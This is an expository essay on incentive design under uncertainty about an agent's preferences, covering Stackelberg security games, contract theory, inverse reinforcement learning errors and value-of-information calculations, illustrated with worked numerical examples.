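# When to learn another agent's preferences before designing incentives for it

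## The designer's three options: guess, hedge or learn first

Incentive design is the study of how one party, the designer, can influence the behaviour of another, the agent, by changing the consequences of that behaviour. The designer sets the payments or rules, and the agent decides what to do under them. Employers, sellers, regulators, teachers and parents all act as designers at times, and very often they do not know what the agent wants. They can then act on their best guess, hedge by choosing a design that does tolerably well whatever the agent wants, or first spend effort on finding out. Decision theory and game theory provide the tools for choosing among these options.

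In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) modelled a child walking home from school. The child enjoys the park and dislikes the road, and left alone he goes to the park and stays there. His parents want him to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. They cannot control where he goes, but they can offer him more television or money for a snack on the way, up to some limit. How much they need to offer depends on how much he likes the park, which they don't know.

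Security planners may also not know an attacker's preferences, and the stakes are higher. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) describes one guard, two targets and an attacker. The guard loses 1 if the attacker hits an unprotected target, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may value both targets equally or care only about target 1. The guard does best to split its time evenly if the attacker values both, but to spend nearly all of it at target 1 if that is the only one he cares about. If the guard stays at target 1 and the attacker values both, he will hit target 2, which is almost always unprotected. Planners use models of this kind in practice. One such system, ARMOR, randomises vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, according to *Developing the Science and Applications of Security Games*, a project summary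 from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California.

Economists' usual example is a firm. In Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), a firm delegates production to an agent whose cost is either low or high. The agent knows its own cost, but the firm knows only the probability of each.

### What is missing, and how a designer might get it

In all these cases, the designer doesn't know the agent's objective, which is whatever the agent tries to maximise. In the theory, this is a utility or reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An incentive is a payment, reward or change of rules that alters what the agent gains from its actions. The designer's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the agent's possible objectives before learning anything.

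A prior is sometimes hard to assess. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) point out in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* that in counter-terrorism, assessing one can be nearly as hard as assessing the attacker's payoffs. They therefore use ranges of possible payoffs without probabilities.

Elicitation is any deliberate effort to learn the agent's objective, either directly, by asking, or indirectly, by inferring it from what the agent does. The guard cannot interview the attacker, but it can spend two thirds of its time at target 1 and one third at target 2, and learn from a single attack whether he values both targets or only target 1. An attacker who values both will attack target 2, where the guard is more often absent, while one who cares only about target 1 will still attack target 1.

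Asking an agent about its preferences can be difficult even when the agent is friendly. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) argue that people find it hard to put accurate numbers on individual situations, and harder still to rank whole plans of action, most of which they have never considered. They also call direct questioning intrusive. A designer who cannot make the agent behave in a certain way probably cannot make it answer questions either.

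### Who moves first, and how the agent responds

Game theorists call the basic encounter a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a strategy, which may be random, such as a patrol schedule with fixed odds. The follower sees the strategy and picks its best response. If the leader knows the follower's objective, it can work out that response in advance and choose the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, called its Stackelberg value. If it has only a prior over the follower's objective, it faces a Bayesian Stackelberg game and maximises its average payoff over the kinds of follower it might meet. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats contracts, pricing, road tolls and security patrols as games of this kind.

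Commitment is the designer's ability to announce a strategy and have the agent believe the designer will follow it. Parents who promise a child a snack only for coming straight home, and then relent, lack this ability. Its absence matters most when the two sides interact repeatedly. In what economists call the ratchet effect, a worker holds back because they expect the boss to raise the quota after a good month.

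That worker is a strategic agent, meaning it considers how its answers and actions will change the designer's later choices. A myopic agent responds optimally to the current incentive and ignores what its response reveals. Most methods for learning an objective from behaviour assume a myopic agent, because its actions can be taken at face value. Zhang and Parkes make the same assumption. They concede that it is hard to satisfy, but think mild violations do little harm.

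Some agents have not yet worked out what is best for them. Over time, a no-regret learner's average payoff comes to match what the best single action in hindsight would have earned, but the learner may play badly for a long while first.

The standard model for an agent that makes a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the child is), actions (walk in some direction, or stay put), the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. Zhang and Parkes set it at 0.7 in their experiments, so a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.7 and a reward two steps away by 0.49. A policy assigns one action to every state, and the agent follows the policy with the largest total discounted reward.

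Parents who find the child in the park cannot tell from that alone how large a treat they need to offer. If the park gives him 1 per step for as long as he stays, his discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. If it gives him 1.5 per step, the total is 5. Getting home ends the walk and was worth between 1 and 2 in the simulations, so he stays in the park in both cases.

### One task, two possible costs

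A much smaller example is enough to compare the three options. A task is worth 10 to the designer. Doing it costs the agent 2 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. The designer offers a bonus b, and the agent does the task if b at least covers the cost. The designer only needs to consider bonuses of 2 and 6. If the bonus is below 2, the agent never does the task. A bonus between 2 and 6 has the same effect as a bonus of 2, and a bonus above 6 has the same effect as a bonus of 6, so in both cases the designer would pay more than necessary.

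| Bonus | Designer's payoff if the cost is 2 | Designer's payoff if the cost is 6 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The averages are 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8 and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4, so a designer who must act on the prior offers 2 and accepts a 40% chance that the task will not get done.

Both bonuses have names in the textbook. An offer of 2 is a shut-down contract, since it excludes the high-cost agent altogether. An offer of 6 is a pooling contract: both kinds of agent accept the same terms. Under pooling the low-cost agent collects 6 for work that costs it 2, and Laffont and Martimort call the surplus of 4 its information rent. The agent earns it purely because the designer cannot tell it apart from the other kind. Offering both bonuses side by side doesn't help, because everyone takes the 6. (In the textbook model the firm can also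 vary the quantity it orders, and it trims the rent by ordering less from the high-cost agent. A single indivisible task takes that lever away.)

The designer's regret is how much less it gets than it would have with full knowledge of the agent's objective. If it offers 2 and the cost is 6, it gets nothing, but an offer of 6 would have brought it 4, so its regret is 4. If it offers 6 and the cost is 2, it gets 4 but could have had 8, so its regret is again 4. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any design can guarantee over all the objectives still possible. The regret in "no-regret learner" is a different quantity, which measures the agent's payoffs against those of its own best action.

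The three options fit on one decision tree, a diagram in which some forks are choices and others are chance events. The designer chooses at the root whether to guess, hedge or learn first.

On the guess branch, the designer offers 2 and gets either 8 or 0, depending on chance. Below, "best guess" means the design with the highest average payoff under the prior, which may differ from the design that suits the most likely objective. Here the two coincide, but if the task were worth 20, the same prior would favour the larger bonus (a certain 14 against an average of 10.8), even though the low cost would still be more likely.

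If the designer hedges, it offers 6 and gets 4 whatever the agent's cost. It gives up 0.8 on average to ensure that the task gets done.

On the learn branch, which is longer, the designer pays for a question or a trial, chance determines the answer, and the designer then picks a bonus. If the answer is unreliable, one more chance fork follows the choice of bonus. Learning can never lower the average payoff before costs, because the designer can ignore the answer, but it may not raise the payoff by more than the question or trial costs.

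Learning first is sometimes clearly worse than hedging, even when one observation would reveal the attacker's preferences. In a variant of their guard example, Blum and colleagues make the attacker equally likely to value target 1 twice as much as target 2 or to value the two equally. The guard still loses 1 from an unprotected hit on target 2, but loses a very large amount, say 1,000, from one on target 1. Suppose the game runs for ten rounds. If the guard spends three fifths of its time at target 1, the first attack reveals the attacker's type, because only an attacker who values target 1 more will strike there. But the attacker is of that type half the time, and he finds target 1 unguarded two fifths of the time, so the expected loss from this test is about 200. If the guard instead spends two thirds of its time at target 1, both types attack target 2 (one is indifferent, and the convention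 is to break ties in the guard's favour). The guard then loses two thirds per round, or less than 7 in total. Knowing the attacker's preferences could not reduce its loss by more than that, so the guard should hedge rather than learn.

### Where the problem comes from

Statisticians and operations researchers developed the idea of weighing whether a question is worth asking. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa recalls starting in operations research in the late 1940s, then studying John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on games and Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. Reading Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) then convinced him that classical statistics was the wrong approach to decisions. In 1961 he and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which made it practical to start from a prior and revise it as observations arrive.

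A paper by Ronald Howard in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) considers a company that bids for a contract while unsure of its own costs and of the lowest rival bid. Howard calculates how much it would be worth to the company to learn each one exactly before bidding. Learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as learning its own cost, although the range of uncertainty about the rival's bid is only twice as wide. If the company knows the rival's bid, it can bid just under it or stay out, whereas knowing its own cost does little to help it win.

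Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did something similar for Markov decision processes, characterising all the reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In both traditions, the observer usually watches behaviour without changing the environment to learn more.

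Principal-agent theory added conflict of interest. Laffont and Martimort trace the principal's difficulty to the combination of different aims and private information. The principal can write a contract that perfectly controls an agent with different aims if the agent has no private information. When the agent has private information but shares the principal's aims, the principal only needs to manage the flow of information, a problem that an earlier "theory of teams" had dealt with.

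Zhang and Parkes combined these strands in 2008 under the name environment design. Their central problem is that the designer doesn't know the agent's objective. The designer also cannot build or command the agent. It can only make small changes to the agent's surroundings, see what the agent does, and change them again. Zhang and Parkes distinguish their work from principal-agent theory partly because that theory mostly takes preferences as known, which is a little unfair, since the basic textbook model includes a hidden cost. A clearer difference is that the environment designer can adjust its changes after observing the agent, while the textbook principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer based on its prior. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, later extended the scheme beyond payments, for instance to a website that rearranges its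 pages so that visitors contribute more.

### The order of the decisions

The designer has to begin with the damage a wrong guess can do, since a harmless error is not worth the effort of avoiding. It can then calculate the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from knowing the other agent's objective exactly instead of acting on the prior, and is the most that any question can be worth. Next it should see how well a hedge would do without any learning.

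If learning still looks worthwhile, the designer must pick a method: ask the agent, watch it, or try out incentives and observe the response. What the designer learns can only be as accurate as its model of the agent, so it must also consider whether the agent is still learning and whether the agent would gain by misleading it. It also needs a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance for ending the elicitation and acting on what it has learned. That rule is hardest to write when nobody knows how good the best achievable outcome is, because the designer cannot tell how much it would give up by stopping.

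## How a guessed objective misleads the designer

A wrong guess about what the agent wants does harm only once the designer uses it to design incentives. The size of the error doesn't determine the harm, since a large error may change nothing and a tiny one can eliminate everything the designer hoped to gain. Some wrong guesses also go unnoticed for a long time because the agent's behaviour is consistent with them.

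### Incentives that fall just short

Zhang and Parkes point out that a seller who has learned the shape of a buyer's objective, but not its size, could still make the mistake of offering a five-dollar discount on a car, which would not persuade anyone to buy it. As with the child in the park, behaviour alone doesn't reveal the size, because an agent whose rewards were all 1,000 times larger would make the same choices, but changing those choices would take a payment 1,000 times larger.

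An incentive designer needs to know the scale of the agent's reward function, because the agent adds the payment to whatever it already wants. For some other purposes the scale is irrelevant. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng extracted a reward function from a human expert's behaviour and used it to control a machine. They could give the machine any reward function, so almost any that fitted the expert's behaviour would have worked.

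When the designer guesses too low a cost, the agent does nothing. If the agent in the running example has a cost of 6, it refuses a bonus of 2 and a bonus of 5.99 alike, so the designer learns only that the cost is higher than its offer, not by how much. Offering 5.99 instead of 6 loses the designer its whole payoff of 4, whereas offering 6.01 loses it only 0.01. A designer that is fairly sure of the agent's cost should therefore offer slightly more than its estimate.

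### Designing for an average agent

A designer that is unsure of the agent's cost does worse by offering the average cost, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, than by offering either 2 or 6. The low-cost agent accepts the 3.6 bonus, which is 1.6 more than it needs, and leaves the designer with 6.4. The high-cost agent refuses because the bonus is 2.4 less than it needs. The designer's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 6.4 = 3.84, compared with 4.8 from offering 2 and 4 from offering 6.

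A designer that only counts finished tasks will not notice this mistake, because the agent does the task 60% of the time, exactly as it would for a bonus of 2.

An incentive designer who is unsure of an agent's preferences can't simply plan for the average, because the agent's response to incentives changes abruptly. An agent that might switch at 2 or at 6 does not respond like one that switches at a weighted average of 3.6. Averages do work in some related problems, such as when a household robot chooses its own actions but is unsure how much its owner minds noise and mess. If the owner's reward is a weighted sum of the two, the expected reward of any plan equals its reward under the average weights, so the robot can plan with those.

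### Small errors that flip the response

The same abruptness can ruin a carefully calculated commitment. Suppose an employer can check a piece of work or not, and the worker can take care or cut corners. Careful work is worth 10 to the employer, careless work is worth nothing, and each check costs 4. The effort of taking care lowers the worker's payoff by 1. If the employer checks careless work, the worker loses a privilege worth 2, and the employer gains nothing from that loss.

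The employer announces how often it will check. If it checks with probability p, a worker who cuts corners loses 2p on average, so the worker takes care as long as 2p is at least 1. The employer does best by checking half the time, which gives it 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. It would get 6 by always checking and 0 by never checking.

Suppose the effort really costs the worker 1.02. Cutting corners is then slightly better for the worker than taking care, so the employer pays for its checks and still gets careless work.

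| How often the employer checks | Employer's payoff if effort costs 1 | Employer's payoff if effort costs 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | −2 |
| 51% | 7.96 | 7.96 |
| 55% | 7.8 | 7.8 |

A 2% error in one of the worker's payoffs has reduced the employer's payoff by 10. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) describe the general danger in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*. If the follower's payoffs change slightly, or the follower responds slightly imperfectly, the follower may choose a different action that is far worse for the leader.

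The employer was not just unlucky, because checking as rarely as it can without losing the worker's care brings the worker to the point of indifference. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that such indifference is normal when the best commitment is random. If both sides' payoffs come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the designer has a single best commitment. It is either a fixed action, to which the agent has only one best response, or a random mixture, to which the agent has another best response that is worse for the designer.

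The designer's mixtures of actions that make a particular response best for the agent form a region with flat sides. The designer's payoff is linear across that region, so the designer's best point in it is at a corner. Some corners are fixed actions, and the others lie on a border where another response is equally good for the agent. In zero-sum games, however, the agent's choice between such responses doesn't matter to the designer, because responses that are equally good for the agent are equally bad for the designer.

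A designer can move slightly past the point where the agent is indifferent, say to 50.1%, and lose almost nothing, but only if the designer knows the agent's payoffs almost exactly and the agent never makes a mistake. Theorists rely on this move to defend the convention of breaking ties in the designer's favour.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of decoys on computer networks, drops the second assumption. Its attackers are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better targets but sometimes don't. They attack a target with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is their expected payoff from it and λ measures how reliably they pick the best one. They are equally likely to choose either of two targets with equal expected payoffs, however large λ is.

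Ties were common. On one network, the best commitment against a perfectly rational attacker left the attacker indifferent among nine targets, and the defender's payoff ranged from −63.1 to −91.7 depending on which one the attacker chose. A defender that assumed the most favourable choice would overestimate its payoff by about 17 points. On the other network, five targets tied and the overestimate was about half a point. Rahman and colleagues found that planning for a noisy attacker raised the defender's actual payoff by 46% to 175%, across 144 scenarios with errors in the defender's assumptions and 25 settings of the game. The advantage remained when the attackers did not follow the noisy rule.

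A designer can spot this weakness before announcing anything by checking whether its calculation leaves the agent indifferent. The employer who checks 55% of the time gives up 0.2 and keeps the worker careful as long as the effort lowers the worker's payoff by no more than 1.1.

### Guesses that seem to be confirmed

Suppose the designer in the running example is convinced that the agent's cost is 6. It offers a bonus of 6, and the agent accepts, as predicted. But an agent with a cost of 2 would also have accepted, so the designer has learned nothing, and the probability that the cost is 2 is still 0.6. If the cost is 2, the designer may go on overpaying by 4 per task indefinitely. The designer would discover the opposite mistake immediately, because an agent with a cost of 6 turns down a bonus of 2.

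If an agent responds to an incentive in an unexpected way, the designer can discard its guess about the agent's objective. But the guess can be wrong even when the agent does what the designer expected, and another incentive might then work better. Zhang and Parkes's method for learning an agent's objective by trying out incentives handles this by recording the best result so far and continuing to test only those objectives under which some affordable incentive would improve on it.

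How much a wrong guess matters depends on the designer's goal. If the parents of the child in the park only want him to come straight home, any incentive that achieves this is enough, whatever they believe about the park. For problems of this kind, Zhang and Parkes's method stops as soon as the agent behaves as desired, whether or not the guess was right. The parents may be offering a larger incentive than they need to, but that is a separate problem. A designer that wants the best outcome within its limits on incentives has to keep searching even after it finds an incentive that works.

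*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a similar problem for engineers who write reward functions for self-driving cars, although these engineers are trying to write down their own objective. An engineer tests a reward function in representative traffic scenes, and the car drives well. Later the car comes across a road layout that nobody thought of, and the same reward function makes it drive badly. This happens because many reward functions produce the same driving in the test scenes but different driving elsewhere.

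He and Dragan therefore treat the engineer's reward function as evidence only about the scenes the engineer has considered. Their software looks for a new scene where the engineer's answer would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In a simplified driving task, this method improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes more quickly.

An agent may also deliberately respond in ways that falsely confirm the designer's guess. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that an attacker who responds untruthfully can usually steer a defender to a strategy the defender could have worked out without learning anything. With an honest agent, the warning sign is that its responses never surprise the designer. For example, an employer whose offers nobody has ever refused is quite possibly paying too much.

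### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

A designer that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour also has to guess how the agent turns its wants into actions. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 immediately or walk two steps to a reward of 3. It is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, so the distant reward is worth only 0.75 to it now and it takes the 1. A designer that assumes a discount factor of 0.7 will conclude that the distant reward is worth no more than about 2 to the agent before discounting. If the designer settles on 2, it will expect adding 0.1 to the distant reward to change the agent's choice, since 0.49 × 2.1 is just over 1. But the agent values the improved offer at 0.25 × 3.1, or less than 0.8, so it still takes the 1 and would need a bonus of more than 1 to switch.

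Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour will always involve some error, because no one has a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most inference methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, and a large body of research contradicts both assumptions.

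An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), identifies when an observer with the wrong model and unlimited data will still infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. If the observer assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, any error in the model removes this guarantee. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, the guarantee can survive errors, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But under all the standard models, it fails if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. Even when the guarantee holds, the inferred reward function may have the wrong scale, so a designer who relies on it may offer too small an incentive, such as five dollars off a car.

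These results are about getting the optimal policies exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) instead examines how far off the inferred reward would be. It first shows that, when actions are continuous, any set of observations allows the construction of a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since the person has to deviate from the observer's model at precisely the actions the observer happened to record.

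They then ruled out such cases by assuming, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never drives a person back to an alternative they had begun to like less. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most (2/c) × D, where D is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. Even a small improvement in the model of the person's choices therefore lowers the bound a little.

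If the designer assumes the wrong discount factor, D is at most the error times a multiplier that contains the term 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where γ is the true discount factor and γ′ is the assumed one. This term is about 11 if both factors are near 0.7 and about 10,000 if both are near 0.99, so the guarantee is too weak to be of much use for a very patient agent.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the observer's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position shrank, and there was no sign that a small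 modelling error could cause a large error in the inferred position.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examined larger errors by simulating agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness, undue optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. It used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. The main tests used 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions and up to 30 observed actions. An observer that treated a biased agent as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better.

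In a simulated motorway merge, an observer trying to infer how much drivers cared about speed was hindered less by their short-sighted planning than by not knowing about it. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same however much they cared about speed, but among those who planned three steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. An observer who knew about the short-sightedness removed about half of its uncertainty about these drivers' preferences, compared with almost none for the drivers who planned further ahead. There is also some evidence from real people. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), Pita, Jain and colleagues found that a defender did better by assuming that human attackers have a particular bias in how they judge the odds of each defence.

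### Wrong assumptions about what the agent could have done

An observer can also be wrong about the agent's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

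Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited list, while the robot assumed a different list, inferred what the person cared about and planned its own route. They ran 24 trials for each type of mismatch between the lists. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so regret could be negative if the mistaken robot happened to choose a better route.

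In most trials the robot's belief was somewhat off but it still chose an equally good route, so the median regret was zero for every type of mismatch. The average regret varied much more. It was within 0.04 of zero when the best route was on both the robot's list and the person's. When the best route was only on the robot's list, and the person also had routes that the robot didn't know about, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

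In the worst cases, the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad. The robot wrongly assumes that several shorter routes with less lava were available, and infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

Errors about which options the person had can also cancel out. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two lists, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first list for the second as the second for the first. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is then zero, because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain.

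The clearest warning that the observer has assumed the wrong options is a choice it thought impossible. The observer should then stop trusting its inference and fall back on something safe. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which makes the worst type of mismatch less likely. But fewer choices will then look impossible, so the warning will come less often.

### Errors that change no decision

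The best argument for acting on a guess is that many wrong guesses are harmless. In the running example, a bonus of 2 has the higher average payoff whenever a low cost is more likely than not. The true probability of a low cost is 0.6, but a designer that believed it was 0.51 or 0.95 would make the same offer. A designer that believed it was 0.45 would offer 6 and earn 0.8 less per task on average.

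Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, mention a case with three targets in which estimates that are off by 25% and 100% still lead to the best patrol. They also analyse a guard who protects two targets and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds.

Suppose the attacker values the targets at 0.6 and 0.4. The guard's best plan is to divide its time between them in proportion to how much it thinks the attacker values each one. If it thinks both values are 0.5, the attacker strikes the first target and succeeds half the time. If it thinks they are 0.7 and 0.3, the attacker strikes the second and succeeds 70% of the time. Both estimates are off by 0.1, but the second leaves the guard much worse off.

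Defenders usually train a model of an attacker to predict as accurately as possible, then plan against it. Perrault and colleagues instead trained a model to maximise the defender's estimated payoff, so it would be accurate mainly about the targets that mattered. On data from human subjects, the conventional model's prediction error was 2% to 20% lower, but the defender did worse with it.

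## Calculating what the knowledge is worth

A wrong guess about the agent's cost can lose the designer its whole payoff, or it can make no difference. To decide whether to learn the cost first, the designer needs to know how much better it would do on average if it did. It can work this out before asking anybody anything:

1. List the objectives the agent might have and give each one a probability.
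2. Find the best incentive for each objective.
3. Calculate the average payoff from acting now, using the single incentive that does best under the prior.
4. Calculate the average payoff from learning first and then choosing an incentive.
5. Subtract the payoff from acting now from the payoff from learning first, and compare the difference with the cost of learning.

In the running example, the best bonus equals the agent's cost, which is either 2 or 6. A designer that acts now offers 2 and gets 4.8 on average. A designer that knew the cost would get 8 from a low-cost agent and 4 from a high-cost one, so its average would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. The value of perfect information is the difference, 1.6.

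All of the 1.6 comes from high-cost agents. If the cost is 2, the designer would have offered 2 anyway, so it gains nothing by finding out. In the 40% of cases where the cost is 6, knowing the cost turns a refused offer into a payoff of 4. The value of perfect information therefore equals the average regret of the best guess.

The designer's expected payoff from learning has to be compared with the best it could expect without learning. A cautious designer that had planned to offer 6, for a certain payoff of 4, might think that knowing the cost would gain it 2.4. But it could gain 0.8 without learning anything, by lowering its offer to 2, so knowing the cost is worth only 1.6.

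The general formula needs four symbols. Let θ be a possible objective, P(θ) its prior probability, d a design (such as a bonus or a patrol schedule), and u(d, θ) the designer's payoff when it chooses d and an agent with objective θ responds. Then:

Value of acting now = max over d of [ Σ P(θ) × u(d, θ) ]

Value with full knowledge = Σ P(θ) × [ max over d of u(d, θ) ]

Σ means the sum over all possible objectives, and "max over d" means choosing the design that makes the bracket largest. In the first line, the designer has to pick one design for all objectives, while in the second it picks a separate one for each objective. The value of perfect information is the second line minus the first.

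### The value of an imperfect answer

Few questions reveal an agent's objective exactly. Suppose the designer can ask the agent's former employer whether the agent's cost is low or high, and the employer is right 80% of the time in either case. Out of 100 agents, 60 have a low cost, and former employers will describe 48 of them as low-cost and 12 as high-cost. Of the 40 with a high cost, former employers will describe 32 as high-cost and 8 as low-cost.

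| Answer | How often | Probability that the cost is 2 | Average payoff from offering 2 | Average payoff from offering 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 56% | 86% | 6.86 | 4 |
| "High" | 44% | 27% | 2.18 | 4 |

The designer should offer 2 if it hears "low" and 6 if it hears "high". Its average payoff is then 0.56 × 6.86 + 0.44 × 4, or 5.6. That is 0.8 more than it gets by acting now, so the question is worth 0.8. If the answer costs less than that, the designer should ask.

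For any question q, let r be a possible answer, P(r) the probability of getting it, and P(θ | r) the probability of objective θ once the designer has heard it. Bayes' rule gives this last probability as P(r | θ) × P(θ) / P(r), where P(r | θ) is the chance of hearing r if the objective is θ. Then:

Value of q = Σ P(r) × [ max over d of Σ P(θ | r) × u(d, θ) ] − value of acting now

The first Σ is over answers and the second is over objectives. The designer should ask q when its value is greater than c, the cost of asking.

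In the running example, let p be the probability that the cost is low and a the probability that the former employer's answer is right. Suppose p is at least 0.5, so the designer would offer 2 without asking. Only the answer "high" could change that offer. The answer is "high" and correct with probability (1 − p) × a, in which case raising the bonus to 6 gains the designer 4. It is "high" and wrong with probability p × (1 − a), in which case raising the bonus wastes 4. The formula therefore reduces to 4 × (a − p), and asking is worth that much if the former employer is right more often than the designer's own guess (a > p), and nothing otherwise.

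Programmers use the same calculation in software that has to decide whether to interrupt its user. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to systems that recommend products, where the unknown objective is the customer's taste. Each calculation is simple, but with a million products, there are about 500 billion pairs that a system could ask a customer to compare. The paper's method instead searches over imaginary products whose features vary continuously, then substitutes the nearest real ones.

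*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to assistants built on large language models. For example, a user asks an assistant to book a flight to London but doesn't mention a budget, a departure time or how much they mind a stopover. The assistant considers a few questions, estimates the value of each, subtracts a penalty for the user's time and effort, and asks the one with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it books the flight.

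### Using the knowledge more than once

The designer pays for an answer once but may use it many times. Suppose it has to set one bonus in advance for n tasks, and the agent's cost stays the same throughout. Perfect information is then worth 1.6 × n, and a question to the former employer is worth 0.8 × n. If the former employer charges 3, the designer loses by asking when there are three tasks, because the answer is worth only 2.4, but gains when there are four, because it is worth 3.2. If the agent has a 10% chance of leaving after each task, it will complete ten tasks on average, so the answer is worth 8.

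The value doesn't grow with the number of tasks if the designer can change the bonus after each one. A myopic agent that turns down a bonus of 2 reveals that its cost is 6, and the designer can offer 6 from then on. Knowing the cost beforehand only saves the designer the first refusal, which has a 40% chance of happening and would lose it 4. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.6 in total, however many tasks there are. A designer should multiply the value by the number of tasks only if it would otherwise repeat its mistake in all of them, as when it has signed a long contract or offers the same terms to many similar agents at once.

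### Answers that change no decision

Suppose the designer is 95% sure that the agent's cost is low. If it asks the former employer and the answer is "high", the probability of a low cost only falls to 83%. The designer will offer 2 whatever the answer is, so asking is worth nothing even if it is free. Perfect information would still be worth 0.2, because there is a 5% chance that the designer would gain 4 from it.

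De Lara and Gossner (2019) proved a general version of this in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define the confidence set as all the beliefs under which the action that is best now would still be best. Information has positive value if and only if there is some chance that it will move the decision-maker's belief outside this set. In the running example, if the designer prefers to offer 2, its confidence set contains every probability of a low cost from 50% to 100%.

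In one of their examples, there are two possible states of the world and three actions worth considering. The first pays 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the second pays 2 in both, and the third pays nothing in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. The second, safe action is best as long as the probability of state 2 is between 1/3 and 4/5. If the decision-maker starts at 50%, a question that will move the probability to either 35% or 65% is worth nothing, because the safe action is still best after either answer, even though the probability has changed considerably.

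A question may remove as much uncertainty as any yes-or-no question can and still be nearly worthless. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) describes a household energy system that makes deals with the neighbours on behalf of its owner, Alice. It can offer a neighbour some of her battery capacity now (deal x) or some energy in 15 minutes' time (deal y). It can make both offers, one after the other, but only one deal can go through. The system knows how much deal x is worth to Alice, u_x, but it knows only that deal y is worth between 1/2 and 1, with all values equally likely. It can ask her whether deal y is worth more than 3/4.

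Let u_x be 0.7, and suppose the neighbour would accept each deal with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The system should offer the better deal first and the other only if the first is refused. Without asking, it expects deal y to be worth 0.75, so it offers y first. The average result is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55.

If Alice answers yes, deal y is worth 7/8 on average and the system still offers it first. If she answers no, deal y is worth only 5/8 on average, so the system offers x first. The average result is 0.6125 after a yes and about 0.506 after a no. The two answers are equally likely, so the average after asking is about 0.559, and the question is worth about 0.009.

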